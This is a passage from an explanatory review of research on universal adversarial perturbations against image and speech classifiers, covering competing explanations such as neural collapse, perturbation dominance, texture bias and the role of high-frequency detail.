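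About 150 directions captured most of these changes. However, the changes caused by random noise also lay in a small number of directions, so this result could just be due to how sound is converted to coefficients. The researchers therefore tested whether the directions could fool the network. They scaled each one to a norm of 100, a typical size for the changes their universal perturbations cause in the coefficients. The top 50 directions from the label-changing perturbations had an average fooling rate of 56.3%, compared with 18.7% for the top 50 from random noise.

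For 42 of the 50 adversarial directions, the network labelled more than half of the misclassified recordings "left" or "unknown", and for 31 of them the share was above 80%. The share exceeded half for only 16 of the 50 directions from random noise, and exceeded 70% for only one.

The fooling rates are not directly comparable with the 37.9% for universal perturbations, since the researchers changed the coefficients directly and there may be no sound that has the same effect on every recording. The labels are more informative, because the researchers had computed each original perturbation for one recording, with no requirement that it work on others, and the shared directions still led mainly to the usual dominant labels. So the bias towards "left" and "unknown" exists before anyone searches for a universal pattern.

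The geometric and sensitivity accounts are compatible, and in a linear classifier they describe the same fact. The direction from class j to class t is w_t − w_j. If w_t is much longer than the other weight vectors, it makes up most of this difference for every starting class, so the directions towards t are nearly the same. A long w_t also lets a small pattern change the logit of t by a large amount.

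### How much easier is brain coral to reach?

Brain coral was also the easiest target when Ye and colleagues computed targeted perturbations for VGG16. The table compares their targeted fooling ratios for each class with those of an earlier method by Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020).

| Target (ImageNet class number) | 2020 method | FG-UAP |
|---|---|---|
| 109 (brain coral) | 91.40% | 93.73% |
| 800 | 81.08% | 83.67% |
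| 1 | 82.25% | 83.32% |
| 300 | 80.55% | 83.22% |
| 900 | 80.28% | 82.43% |
| 100 | 71.67% | 78.07% |
| 500 | 78.77% | 78.07% |
| 600 | 24.27% | 77.35% |
| 200 | 48.03% | 76.28% |
| 700 | 75.47% | 75.71% |
| 400 | 66.21% | 72.67% |

With FG-UAP, brain coral is about ten percentage points ahead of the next label, but the comparison somewhat favors it. Targeted FG-UAP adds a term for the target class to the untargeted objective, which by itself already leads VGG16 to predict "brain coral". Both parts of the objective therefore lead to the same label when brain coral is the target, whereas they may conflict for other targets. However, brain coral is ahead by a similar margin with the 2020 method, which does not use this objective.

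Of the ten other classes, the same four (1, 300, 800 and 900) are easiest to target with both methods, which suggests that some labels are easier to reach on this network. The method still matters a lot for certain targets. Class 600 has a targeted fooling ratio of 24% with the 2020 method but 77% with FG-UAP. A low ratio may therefore mean only that the search did not find a good pattern.

### Neural collapse

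Ye and colleagues explain universal perturbations by what happens in the network's last-layer features, the list of numbers h(x) from which it computes the logits. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied networks that continue to train after they already label every training image correctly. They found that the last-layer features settle into a simple arrangement, which they named neural collapse. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, give its four parts:

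1. The features of all training images in a class converge to the class average.
2. The class averages, measured from the overall average, become equally long and spread as far apart as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1), which is an angle of about 96 degrees for ten classes.
3. The final layer's weights for each class line up with that class's average.
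4. The network's choice of label becomes equivalent to picking the class with the nearest average.

Ye and colleagues argue that images lose most of their differences in this layer, so one perturbation can change the model's prediction for many of them. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) repeats this account.

To test this, Ye and colleagues computed a standard measure of neural collapse, Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†), before and after adding the perturbation. Σ_W describes how widely features vary around their own class average, and Σ_B describes how widely the class averages vary around the overall average. The symbol † denotes the pseudoinverse, which extends the inverse to every matrix, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. A smaller value means that features vary less within classes relative to the differences between classes. For clean images, the values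 were comparable to those in the original study of neural collapse. After perturbation, the collapse was stronger. They conclude that the perturbation gathers the features of unrelated images around a new direction, so most of the images receive the label that the network gives to the perturbation itself.

Ye and colleagues grouped the perturbed images by predicted label, which weakens this measurement. Su and colleagues warn that the usual measures of collapse assume classes of equal size and become unreliable when predicted labels are unbalanced. With FG-UAP, VGG16 gives so many images the same label that many other groups would contain only one or two images, and a group of one has no internal variation.

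Su and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 help to separate gathering from the ordinary effects of an attack, because they used perturbations computed separately for each image. The perturbed images showed no collapse when grouped by true class, whereas random noise of similar strength left the arrangement almost intact. When the perturbed images were grouped by predicted class, their average features pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean average of that class. A successful attack, universal or not, therefore normally moves an image's feature vector close to the average of the wrong class. However, Su and colleagues found that the attacked images were less tightly grouped than clean ones, while Ye and colleagues found the opposite for universal perturbations. Adding the same pattern to every image could cause the tighter grouping, though the two studies used different datasets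 and networks.

Even if the gathering is real, collapse doesn't explain why it is possible. Collapse makes images of the same class similar, which could explain why a pattern that fools one photograph of a quilt also fools others. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a pattern fitted only to quilts changed VGG16's label for 91.8% of all images, compared with 97.4% for a pattern fitted to every class. Collapse cannot explain this, because in a fully collapsed network the class averages are as far apart as possible. The same perturbation can also affect two images with identical features differently, because its effect depends on the gradients at each image as well as on the features.

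Collapse also occurs mainly on training images. Su and colleagues confirmed earlier findings that it does not hold on test images, and *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* argues that inspection of real networks' features does not support full collapse. Universal perturbations, by contrast, work almost as well on new images as on the ones used to fit them.

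### Which explanations can be true together?

The explanations partly address different questions. The linear argument is about why images gather under one label at all, and the shared directions found in real networks suggest that it applies to them approximately. Region size and sensitivity are competing explanations of which label wins, and the evidence favours sensitivity. On the speech network, region size would predict "silence", which fills almost the whole input space, while sensitivity would predict "left" and "unknown", which are the easiest to reach.

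The winning label on ImageNet changes with the class used to fit the perturbation, so sensitivity cannot be a fixed ranking of labels. In the linear example, the number of images that reach a label depends on how much the perturbation shifts that label's score and how far the score starts behind the top one. Images of quilts and dogs have different runner-up labels, so a perturbation fitted to quilts can favour a different label from one fitted to dogs, even on the same network.

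Neural collapse is compatible with the linear argument, because the final layer of these networks is linear and a perturbation that moves all features in the same direction would favour the same class for every input. It also doesn't conflict with either account of which label wins. In a perfectly collapsed network, the class averages are equally long and equally far from each other, so their arrangement would not favour "brain coral" over any other label.

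## Does the network classify the perturbation and treat the image as noise?

When a universal perturbation makes a network give most images the same label, the network usually gives that label to the perturbation alone as well. One explanation is that the network is classifying the perturbation, while the image acts as noise. Zhang and colleagues argued for this in their 2020 paper on the mutual influence of images and perturbations. This explanation reverses the usual description of an adversarial example, in which the image is the signal and the perturbation is the noise.

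The strict version of this claim is that the network's output for x + v depends only on the perturbation v, not on the photograph x. A looser version is that v usually influences the output more than x does. The looser version has good support, at least for perturbations found by recent methods, but several results contradict the strict one.

### Comparing three responses

Zhang and colleagues give the network three inputs in turn: an image a, a perturbation b, and their sum c = a + b. Each input produces a logit vector. They then measure how closely the logits for the sum follow the logits for each part, using the Pearson correlation coefficient. For two logit vectors L and M, it is

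r = Σ (Lᵢ − L̄)(Mᵢ − M̄) / √( Σ (Lᵢ − L̄)² · Σ (Mᵢ − M̄)² )

Here Lᵢ and Mᵢ are the two logits for class i, L̄ and M̄ are the averages of the two vectors, and the sums run over all classes. The coefficient is 1 if the two vectors rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one rises exactly as the other falls.

Suppose a network with five classes produces these logits:

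| Input | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Class 1 |
| Perturbation | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 | Class 3 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 3 | Class 3 |

The last row is not the total of the first two because a deep network is not linear. The averages of the three rows are 2, 2 and 2.2. For the image and the sum, the numerator is −3 and the denominator is about 22.4, so the correlation is about −0.13. For the perturbation and the sum, the numerator is 18 and the denominator is about 19.1, so the correlation is about 0.94. The logits for the sum closely follow those for the perturbation, even though the image alone had the higher top logit.

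### Does the measure work?

Zhang and colleagues first added pairs of ImageNet photographs together to check that the correlation tracks the network's decisions. In one pair, the correlation with the sum was 0.88 for one photograph and 0.19 for the other, and VGG19 gave the sum the first photograph's label, "wood rabbit". In 445 of 1,000 random pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those cases it was the photograph with the higher correlation.

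In the other 555 pairs, VGG19 gave the sum a label that neither photograph had. The higher of the two correlations still averaged 0.63, not far below the 0.74 in the first group. The measure is therefore good at identifying which input dominates when one does, but a correlation of 0.6 or 0.7 doesn't show that either does.

Zhang and colleagues also tested random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 brightness scale, and the correlation between the photograph and the noisy photograph was still 0.91. That standard deviation is about 25 brightness levels, while a universal perturbation under the usual budget can change each value by at most 10 levels. So if a universal perturbation lowers this correlation much further, its size cannot be the reason.

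Correlations around 0.9 would be hard to obtain if only the top few logits were meaningful and the rest were small random values. If two vectors of 1,000 logits shared one extreme value and were otherwise unrelated, that value would have to lie almost 140 standard deviations above the others to produce a correlation of 0.95.

### Universal and image-dependent perturbations

Zhang and colleagues made their main comparison on VGG19 with one photograph and "sea lion" as the target. With the targeted universal perturbation, the photograph's correlation with the sum of the two dropped almost to zero, and the perturbation's was much higher. The untargeted universal perturbation also had a higher correlation than the photograph, but by a smaller margin. With image-dependent perturbations, the photograph had the higher correlation.

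*Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) repeats the comparison with three more photographs, each on a different network. Each cell below gives the photograph's correlation with the sum, followed by the added input's correlation with the sum.

| Added to the photograph | Lorikeet, VGG19 | Space shuttle, ResNet152 | Water tower, AlexNet |
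|---|---|---|---|
| Another photograph | 0.88 / 0.41 | 0.62 / 0.22 | 0.56 / 0.86 |
| Random noise | 0.97 / 0.21 | 0.97 / 0.24 | 0.92 / 0.56 |
| Targeted universal | 0.06 / 0.95 | −0.12 / 0.91 | 0.10 / 0.89 |
| Untargeted universal | 0.14 / 0.84 | −0.04 / 0.76 | 0.25 / 0.62 |
| Targeted image-dependent | 0.62 / 0.25 | 0.69 / 0.17 | 0.42 / 0.37 |
| Untargeted image-dependent | 0.95 / −0.01 | 0.94 / −0.11 | 0.98 / 0.06 |

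The targeted universal perturbations dominate in all three cases, and each network gave the target label a probability of at least 99.99%. Under the untargeted perturbations, the top labels had much lower probabilities, at 6% for "Yorkshire terrier", 16% for "chow" and 7% for "bib". In these examples, the untargeted perturbations were better at removing the photograph's class than at producing a new one.

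The untargeted image-dependent perturbations barely changed the logits as a whole, but they still changed the label. The lorikeet became a "macaw", the space shuttle an "airliner" and the water tower a "beacon". Each new class is related to the original, so a small reordering of the highest logits may have been enough. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an image-dependent perturbation forms features of the new class only in combination with its own image. They acknowledge that applying their method to these perturbations stretches it, because the method assumes two independent inputs and the attacker computes the perturbation from the image.

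The AlexNet results show why these correlations need a baseline. Random noise did not change the water tower's label, yet its correlation with the noisy image was 0.56, only slightly below the 0.62 for the untargeted universal perturbation. AlexNet may respond to very different inputs in partly the same way, which would raise every correlation. The photograph's correlation with the noisy image was 0.92, so the logits for the noise and the photograph must themselves be correlated. If they were not, the squares of 0.92 and 0.56 could not add up to more than 1. A better sign of dominance on AlexNet is that the photograph's correlation fell from 0.92 with noise to 0.25 with the untargeted universal perturbation.

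### What a correlation leaves out

The correlation ignores scale. If every logit of the perturbation in the five-class example were ten times smaller, its correlation with the sum would still be 0.94, although its top logit would be only 0.5, against 6 for the image. Judging by the axes of the plots, the highest logit was close to 150 for the lorikeet with the targeted perturbation, but below 100 for the perturbation alone. The two logit vectors have nearly the same pattern, but the response is considerably stronger when the photograph is present. The photograph therefore affects the output, even though its own correlation with the sum is only 0.06.

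Adding the perturbation changes the output, since nothing else differs between the clean and the perturbed photograph. But a high correlation between logits does not prove that the network processes the perturbation in a photograph as it processes the perturbation alone, because different internal processing could produce similar logits.

The sample is also small. The main figures use a single photograph, and the supplement adds three more and one failed attack. Later studies covered many more images and examined the network's internals.

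### Following the perturbation through the layers

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, compared how each layer of VGG19 responded to the clean image, the universal perturbation alone and the perturbed image, using 100 images. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The response to the perturbed image was closer to the clean image's in the first few layers, but closer to the perturbation's in the later layers, with a similarity of about 0.75.

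For image-dependent perturbations, the similarity between the perturbation alone and the perturbed image stayed near zero in every layer, which shows that the measure doesn't automatically give high values in deep layers. Random noise disturbed the response most around the third convolutional layer, but the later layers largely recovered the response to the clean image. VGG19 therefore filters out much of the random noise before the output, while the influence of a universal perturbation grows.

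Zhang and colleagues' 2021 study of data-free perturbations found the same shift for untargeted perturbations on VGG16, again with 100 images. During the search, the fooling ratio rose, and so did the similarity between the final logits for the perturbation and those for the perturbed images. That rise is weak evidence by itself, like the correlations that Vadillo and colleagues tracked during their searches.

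They also averaged the logits over all the perturbed validation images. The classes with the highest average logits were nearly the same as for the perturbation alone, and in nearly the same order. Averaging over 50,000 photographs cancels much of what is specific to each one, so the match shows that the perturbation contributes consistently, but not that it outweighs every photograph.

### Perturbations designed to override the image

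*Dominant Patterns* turns the strict claim into a goal for the search. Ye and colleagues look for a perturbation δ within the usual budget that satisfies

f(δ + x) = f(δ) for every image x

where f is the network's output. In practice they maximise the cosine similarity between the two sides, which never match perfectly.

On VGG19, they measured how structurally similar the perturbed image's response was to the photograph's and to the perturbation's through the layers, for all 10,000 test images. The response gradually became less like the photograph's and more like the perturbation's, which had completely taken over by the end of the convolutional layers. They then kept those layers fixed and retrained only the final layers to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. The new network was 87% accurate on clean images, but with the old ImageNet perturbation added, it classified 99.99% of them as "frog".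 Since the final layers were new, the perturbation must have overridden most differences between the photographs before reaching them.

Not every universal perturbation dominates like this. Ye and colleagues counted the labels that VGG19 gave under perturbations from five methods. In the table, GAP and NAG train a second network to produce the perturbations.

| Method | Fooling ratio on VGG19 | Share of images with the top label |
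|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' original method | 77.8% | 15.7% |
| GAP | 80.1% | 8.1% |
| NAG | 83.8% | 1.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues' 2020 method | 95.0% | 87.3% |
| *Dominant Patterns* | 97.5% | 92.9% |

With the GAP perturbation, VGG19's most common label covered only 8% of images. If the network had simply been classifying the perturbation, nearly all the fooled images would have had the same label, so the photographs must have played a large part in determining which wrong label each one received. The NAG figure is harder to interpret because NAG can produce many different perturbations, and a count that pooled several of them could hide a dominant label for each. Still, the table suggests that "images behave like noise" describes the more recent, stronger perturbations much better than universal perturbations in general.

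Making the network ignore the image is not always the best way to fool it. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues compared this objective with pushing the logits away from those of the clean image. On ResNet152, the first objective achieved a fooling ratio of 80.2% and the second 90.2%. The first did slightly better on only one of the five networks, GoogLeNet.

### Do the photographs used in the search matter?

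If images are only background noise, a perturbation fitted to one collection of photographs should work on another. Zhang and colleagues tested this by computing targeted perturbations from photographs the network had not been trained on, taken from COCO, VOC and Places365, a collection of scenes such as rooms and landscapes. They tested all the perturbations on ImageNet photographs. The table gives the average targeted fooling ratio for eight target classes.

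| Photographs used in the search | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 48.6% | 59.9% | 75.0% | 71.6% | 66.3% |
| COCO | 47.2% | 59.8% | 75.1% | 68.8% | 65.7% |
| VOC | 46.9% | 58.9% | 74.7% | 68.8% | 65.2% |
| Places365 | 42.6% | 60.0% | 73.4% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

Most of the differences are small. The largest, seven percentage points on VGG19 with Places365, is mainly due to one target, "fig", whose ratio fell from 74.4% to 24.3%. Without it, the two averages would be within about one point of each other. Zhang and colleagues found similar results for networks trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. On ResNet20, the unrelated photographs did slightly better than the original ones.

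So the perturbation does not depend on the particular objects in the training photographs. This result is expected if the network treats images as noise, but also if it is roughly linear. In a linear classifier, a perturbation adds the same shift to every image's logits, so the choice of images for a targeted search matters little, even though each image's own logits still affect its label. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

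Zhang and colleagues repeated the search for "sea lion" using blank white images or Gaussian noise as the background instead of photographs. Neither perturbation produced the target label on more than 0.7% of the test images for any of the five networks. The one fitted to white images looked like the successful perturbations, and the network classified it as "sea lion" on its own. It was therefore a feature of the network, but too weak to determine the label when added to most photographs. The one fitted to noise had stripes, and the network classified it as "zebra".

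Untargeted perturbations show a milder version of this. In a 2021 study, Zhang and colleagues fitted perturbations to several kinds of artificial image. The fooling ratios, averaged over five networks, were 62% for flat images, 61% for uniform noise and 68% for Gaussian noise. Artificial "jigsaw" images, which mix coarse and fine patterns and are smooth in places, reached 84%. ImageNet photographs reached about 94% with the same method. The search seems to need a background with some of the structure of natural images, which random noise lacks.

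The content of the photographs also matters less when there are more of them. With only ten ImageNet photographs, the targeted fooling ratio on VGG16 was 66.0%, but with ten photographs from Places365 it was 0.7%. With 100 photographs the ratios were 78.7% and 53.1%, and with 1,000 they were almost equal, at 81.6% and 81.7%. The gap at ten could be due to an unlucky sample, but ImageNet photographs also did better at 100. The variety of the images matters too. When Ye and colleagues searched with 4,000 artificial pictures of only four classes, the share of images with the dominant label fell from 93% to 55% on VGG19 and from 78% to 28% on DenseNet121.

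### Images that resist

The average targeted fooling ratios in the table above range from about 43% to 75%, so at least a quarter of the images did not receive the target label. On AlexNet, the ImageNet-fitted perturbations moved about 41% of images to other wrong labels. A network that responded only to the perturbation would have given every image the same label.

Zhang and colleagues examined in detail one image on which the attack failed, a photograph of a pineapple. When they added a targeted universal perturbation to it, VGG19 still classified it as "pineapple" with a probability of 99.9%. The sum had a correlation of 0.85 with the photograph and 0.28 with the perturbation, so for this image the perturbation was the weaker input and behaved like noise. The photograph also overpowered a photograph of a jeep when the two were added together.

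When Zhang and colleagues attacked VGG19 with "red panda" as the target in their layer-wise study, success rates ranged from about 40% for the most resistant classes to 100% for the least. Peacocks, with their repeated feather pattern, were among the resistant classes, and plain white washbasins were among the vulnerable ones. The similarity between the clean and perturbed image in the sixth convolutional layer was about 0.9 for images with a lot of fine detail and about 0 for images with little.

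Resistance to perturbation also carries over between networks. In Zhang and colleagues' 2021 study, 4,745 of the 50,000 validation images kept their labels on GoogLeNet and 4,890 did on ResNet152, each under a perturbation made for that network. The two groups shared 2,749 images, compared with about 460 expected by chance. Whether a perturbation succeeds therefore depends partly on stable properties of the photograph. These results suggest that the image and the perturbation both affect the label, and that the perturbation usually has more influence.

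### Perturbations that spare most classes

The most direct evidence against the strict claim is that an attacker can add the same perturbation to every image and affect only chosen classes. A network that ignored the image could not tell those classes from the others.

In *CD-UAP*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) looked for perturbations that change the network's labels for images from chosen classes but not for images from other classes. Half of each training batch came from the chosen classes and half from the others. They optimized the perturbation so that the original label would no longer rank first for images in the first half, but would be preserved for images in the second. On CIFAR-10, one such perturbation lowered a ResNet20's accuracy by 81 percentage points on seven chosen classes and by 5 points on the other three.

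The separation was less clean on ImageNet, where the perturbation had a larger budget of 15 brightness levels. Across four networks, a perturbation aimed at three kinds of aircraft lowered accuracy by 65 to 79 points on those classes and by 16 to 18 points on all other classes. For a group of space-related classes, the attack was barely selective on VGG16, where accuracy fell by 20 points on the chosen classes and 18.5 on the rest.

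Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, went further and chose both the class to attack and the label it should receive. In one test, the perturbation was meant to make the network label wigs as "lab coat". Over ten random pairs of ImageNet classes and four networks, again with a budget of 15, about 75% of images from the attacked class received the chosen label, compared with about 16% from other classes. For one pair of German road signs, every image of the attacked sign received the chosen label, and so did fewer than 2% of the other images. Benz and colleagues suggest that road signs are easier because pictures of the same sign vary little.

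However, the perturbations in both studies had a strong tendency to affect images outside the chosen classes too. Without the part of the objective that protects other classes, the double-targeted perturbations moved 74.5% of the other images to the chosen label on ImageNet, and 98.7% on CIFAR-10. In the *CD-UAP* experiments, a perturbation fitted only to five chosen classes of CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy by 63 points on those classes and by 54 points on the other 95. An ordinary search therefore finds perturbations that override almost any image, even when it uses images from only a few classes. Perturbations that depend on the image also exist, but the search objective has to select for them explicitly.

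A perturbation can be selective, changing the labels of some classes but not others, even if it affects the logits in the same way for every image. Suppose it always lowers the logit for "wig" by 5 and raises the logit for "lab coat" by 3. A picture of a wig with logits of 6 for "wig" and 2 for "lab coat" then has logits of 1 and 5, so its label changes to "lab coat". A picture of a candle with logits of 6 for "candle" and 2 for "lab coat" then has logits of 6 and 5, so its label stays "candle". The outcomes differ only because of the images' own logits, which the network could not use if it treated the images as noise.

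## Why do universal perturbations look like textures, and which parts of them do the work?

A universal perturbation has to push very different photographs towards the same label, wherever the objects in them are. Small details repeated across the image suit this task, and people usually see such details when they magnify a perturbation. The details sometimes form a plain texture and sometimes look like pieces of the target class, such as the animal heads and car outlines that Park and colleagues saw.

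### What magnification shows

Researchers stretch the contrast of a universal perturbation to inspect it. Park and colleagues clipped values more than three standard deviations from zero and rescaled the rest to fill the brightness range. When they trained a network on the narrower task of telling six kinds of bird apart, the perturbations became more specific. One contained the outline of a chicken and another the neck of an ostrich. Searches for "feline" from different starting points gave similar-looking patterns.

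Such pictures can be misleading, however. For the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes, Park and colleagues hand-picked those with the clearest patterns. On CIFAR-10, the search sometimes failed for "bird" and "cat" and left nothing recognisable. We also can't tell which parts of a pattern affect the network just by looking at it. For example, a bird's head might be a by-product, and the speckle around it might change the label.

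### Scoring one patch at a time

To find out which parts of a perturbation matter most, Park and colleagues used a ResNet-18 network trained on ten broad classes, each made up of six ImageNet classes. They cut 64 random squares of 80 by 80 pixels from each perturbation, each covering about an eighth of the image. They then added each square on its own to the test images and measured how often the network gave the target label. The target class was easiest to recognise in the squares that produced that label most often.

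A square could also score highly just because it is stronger. An ℓ2 limit applies to the perturbation as a whole, so the search can concentrate most of it in a few places, and the squares did vary widely in norm. Park and colleagues therefore scaled every square up to the norm of the strongest one before testing it. Squares from perturbations with an ℓ∞ limit had similar norms and didn't need this correction, and there too the recognisable ones worked best. As with the magnified patterns, though, the researchers judged recognisability by eye and knew which class to look for.

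The unrecognisable parts also contribute to the attack. When Park and colleagues blanked out the weakest squares of ℓ∞ perturbations, the targeted fooling ratio fell. It also fell when they replaced those squares with copies of the best one. If each square added independent evidence for "bird", the copies should have raised the ratio. The weak squares must therefore work in combination with the rest of the pattern, though nobody has explained how.

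A likeness that people can see doesn't affect every network. When Park and colleagues amplified a "bird" perturbation, two ordinary networks gave the label "bird" more often, but an adversarially trained network didn't respond at any strength. It also didn't respond to the amplified squares, including the most birdlike ones.

### Moving the pattern

In their other test, Park and colleagues shifted perturbations horizontally and vertically in steps of four pixels, wrapping anything that left one edge around to the opposite edge. They used 256 test images and compared universal perturbations with image-dependent ones of the same norm. When image-dependent perturbations were shifted by more than eight pixels, their targeted fooling ratio dropped to 10%, the chance level for ten classes. Universal perturbations lost some of their effect, but their ratio stayed above chance after much larger shifts.

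The search used no shifted copies of the images, so it didn't directly train the perturbation to tolerate shifts. Park and colleagues argue that this tolerance follows from universality. Here δ is the perturbation, x is a photograph and T is a shift, such as 20 pixels to the right.

1. The shifted photograph T(x) is still an ordinary photograph, so a universal perturbation should work on it, and the network gives T(x) + δ the target label.
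2. Shifting this whole picture back by 20 pixels gives x + T⁻¹(δ), the original photograph with a shifted perturbation.
3. If the network's answers don't depend on where things are in the picture, it gives this picture the target label as well.

So the shifted perturbation works on x, and since x could be almost any photograph, the shifted perturbation is also universal. The argument fails for an image-dependent perturbation, which is not guaranteed to work on T(x). Real networks are only approximately shift-invariant, which may be why universal perturbations lose some of their effect when shifted. The same reasoning applies to any other change that turns ordinary photographs into ordinary photographs, such as mirroring.

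The argument doesn't require the pattern to repeat. A single bird's head in one corner would pass the shift test if the network responded to heads anywhere in the image. Repetition may instead help because some copies will fall on plain areas of the photograph, where little else interferes with them.

### Why the shapes need many images

Park and colleagues also varied the number of images used in the search. The "bird" pattern became easier to recognise with more images, but clear shapes appeared only with about 64 or more.

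A perturbation optimized for one image can rely on how that image's details affect the network. It may only need to strengthen an edge that is already there, in which case the perturbation alone looks like nothing in particular. This fits the finding that an image-dependent perturbation forms features of the new class only when combined with its image. When the perturbation is optimized over many images, averaging the gradients cancels most changes that suit only one of them. The changes that remain have to count as evidence for "bird" against almost any background. Zhang and colleagues describe them as target-class features that are robust to the background.

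Altered copies of a single photograph can also provide the variety. When Park and colleagues fitted perturbations to many such copies, the patterns looked similar to ordinary universal ones, though less distinct. The threshold of 64 is approximate, since it comes from judging patterns by eye for one target class.

### One perturbation, several labels

A network can give different parts of the same perturbation different labels. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, built a perturbation without photographs by searching for a pattern that makes a network's layers respond as strongly as possible. Partway through the search, DenseNet121 classified the whole pattern as "safe". They then cropped regions from it and enlarged them to full size, and the network labeled these "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". Some other crops shared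 a label, but their heatmaps, which mark the areas that influenced the classification, still differed.

A dominant label therefore doesn't imply a single dominant feature. The network assigns the label to the whole pattern, much as it may classify a photograph of a kitchen as "refrigerator" although part of it shows a toaster. Several textures can each raise the scores of several classes, and "safe" can be the dominant label because its total score is highest.

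Enlarging the crops complicates this reading. If a crop half the picture's width is enlarged to full width, stripes 5 pixels apart become 10 pixels apart, and the network may associate the coarser stripes with another class. The crops might then get new labels even if the perturbation were the same everywhere. Park and colleagues left their squares at the original size, and their strongest squares all pushed images towards the same target. But they had optimised their perturbations for that target, whereas Lee and colleagues had not chosen any label. A targeted perturbation may well be more uniform than an untargeted one.

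Lee and colleagues also used the crops as substitute photographs during the search. Their fooling ratio averaged 90.0% over five networks, compared with 88.0% for the best earlier method they compared that also used no photographs. The gain may not be due to the crops alone, since the method also rotates, rescales and shuffles them and gives more weight to crops on which the network is hard to fool.

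### Do networks favour textures anyway?

One possible reason textures make good perturbations is that networks depend on textures to recognise ordinary objects. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same everywhere. A single bottle is an object by this definition, but a wall of bottles or a pattern that repeats the same bird's head is a texture.

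In one study, people and networks classified 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. Small details are also enough to classify much of ImageNet. A network limited to squares of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how they fit together, had the correct class among its top five guesses for 70% of photographs, compared with 92.9% for an unrestricted ResNet-50.

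Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion that networks rely on texture. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, they found that the mixed pictures often show neither class clearly. People often disagreed about which texture they were seeing. When convolutional networks could predict any ImageNet label, they predicted the texture's class for 21% of the pictures and the shape's class for 4%.

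Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of information at a time instead of setting two against each other. An ordinary ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away fine texture. It kept 83% when they cut the pictures into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6-by-6 grid. They conclude that such networks mainly use local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts. But shuffling small pieces may destroy more information than smoothing does. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this by using a fixed set of hand-designed image measurements to estimate how much each change reduces the differences between classes. When blurring and warping reduced those differences equally,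 all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which again points to texture.

The dispute matters less for universal perturbations than for ordinary recognition. Both sides find that networks respond strongly to small details, and a faint head or wheel could count as local shape or, if it repeats, as texture. The pieces in the 3-by-3 grid are about 75 pixels wide, which is close to the 80-pixel squares in which Park and colleagues found recognisable fragments. The pieces in the 6-by-6 grid are smaller, at about 37 pixels wide.

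Burgert and colleagues object that the texture in the mixed pictures covers the background as well as the object, which gives it an unfair advantage. A universal perturbation has the same advantage because it also covers the whole picture, so this coverage makes the mixed pictures a better model of a universal attack.

### Fine detail wins

Any image can be written as a sum of waves. Low frequencies (long waves) make up the smooth areas and broad shapes, and high frequencies (short waves) make up sharp edges and fine textures. In the study where they tracked perturbations through the layers of VGG19, Zhang and colleagues also tested which frequencies influence the network most.

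One experiment combined the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another. To a person, the result mostly looks like the low-frequency photograph. One version split the frequencies at a wavelength of about 19 pixels. When the two halves were shown separately, VGG19's accuracy was comparable, at 23.1% on the high-frequency images and 16.1% on the low-frequency ones. On the combined images, it predicted the class of the high-frequency photograph 16.0% of the time and that of the low-frequency photograph only 0.9%. So fine detail overrides coarse structure even when neither photograph has been optimised to fool a network.

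Universal perturbations fool networks mostly through their fine detail. Zhang and colleagues repeated their search with a filter that removed waves longer than about 7.5 pixels from the perturbation. This made the perturbation much harder to see, but the fooling ratio fell only from 94.4% to 90.1% on VGG19 and from 86.7% to 78.4% on ResNet152. When they instead forced the perturbation to be smooth, it fooled far fewer images. They conclude that only high-frequency perturbations can fool most images.

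Natural photographs consist mostly of low and middle frequencies, so they contain little that interferes with a finely detailed perturbation. This also explains why peacocks and other classes with dense, repeating detail are harder to attack than plain washbasins. Recognisable fragments are consistent with the frequency result, because the outline of a head consists of thin edges, which need high frequencies.

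### Textures drawn at random

If fine texture is so effective, an attacker might not need to optimise the pattern at all. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, noticed that universal perturbations resemble procedural noise, the formula-based textures that graphics artists use for natural-looking surfaces. They tested two kinds:

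- Perlin noise starts from random slopes at the points of a grid and blends them into a smooth, hilly surface S(x, y). The researchers then took sin(2πφ·S(x, y)), which turns the hills into curving bands, with a larger φ giving thinner bands.
- Gabor noise scatters many copies of a small striped patch over the picture.

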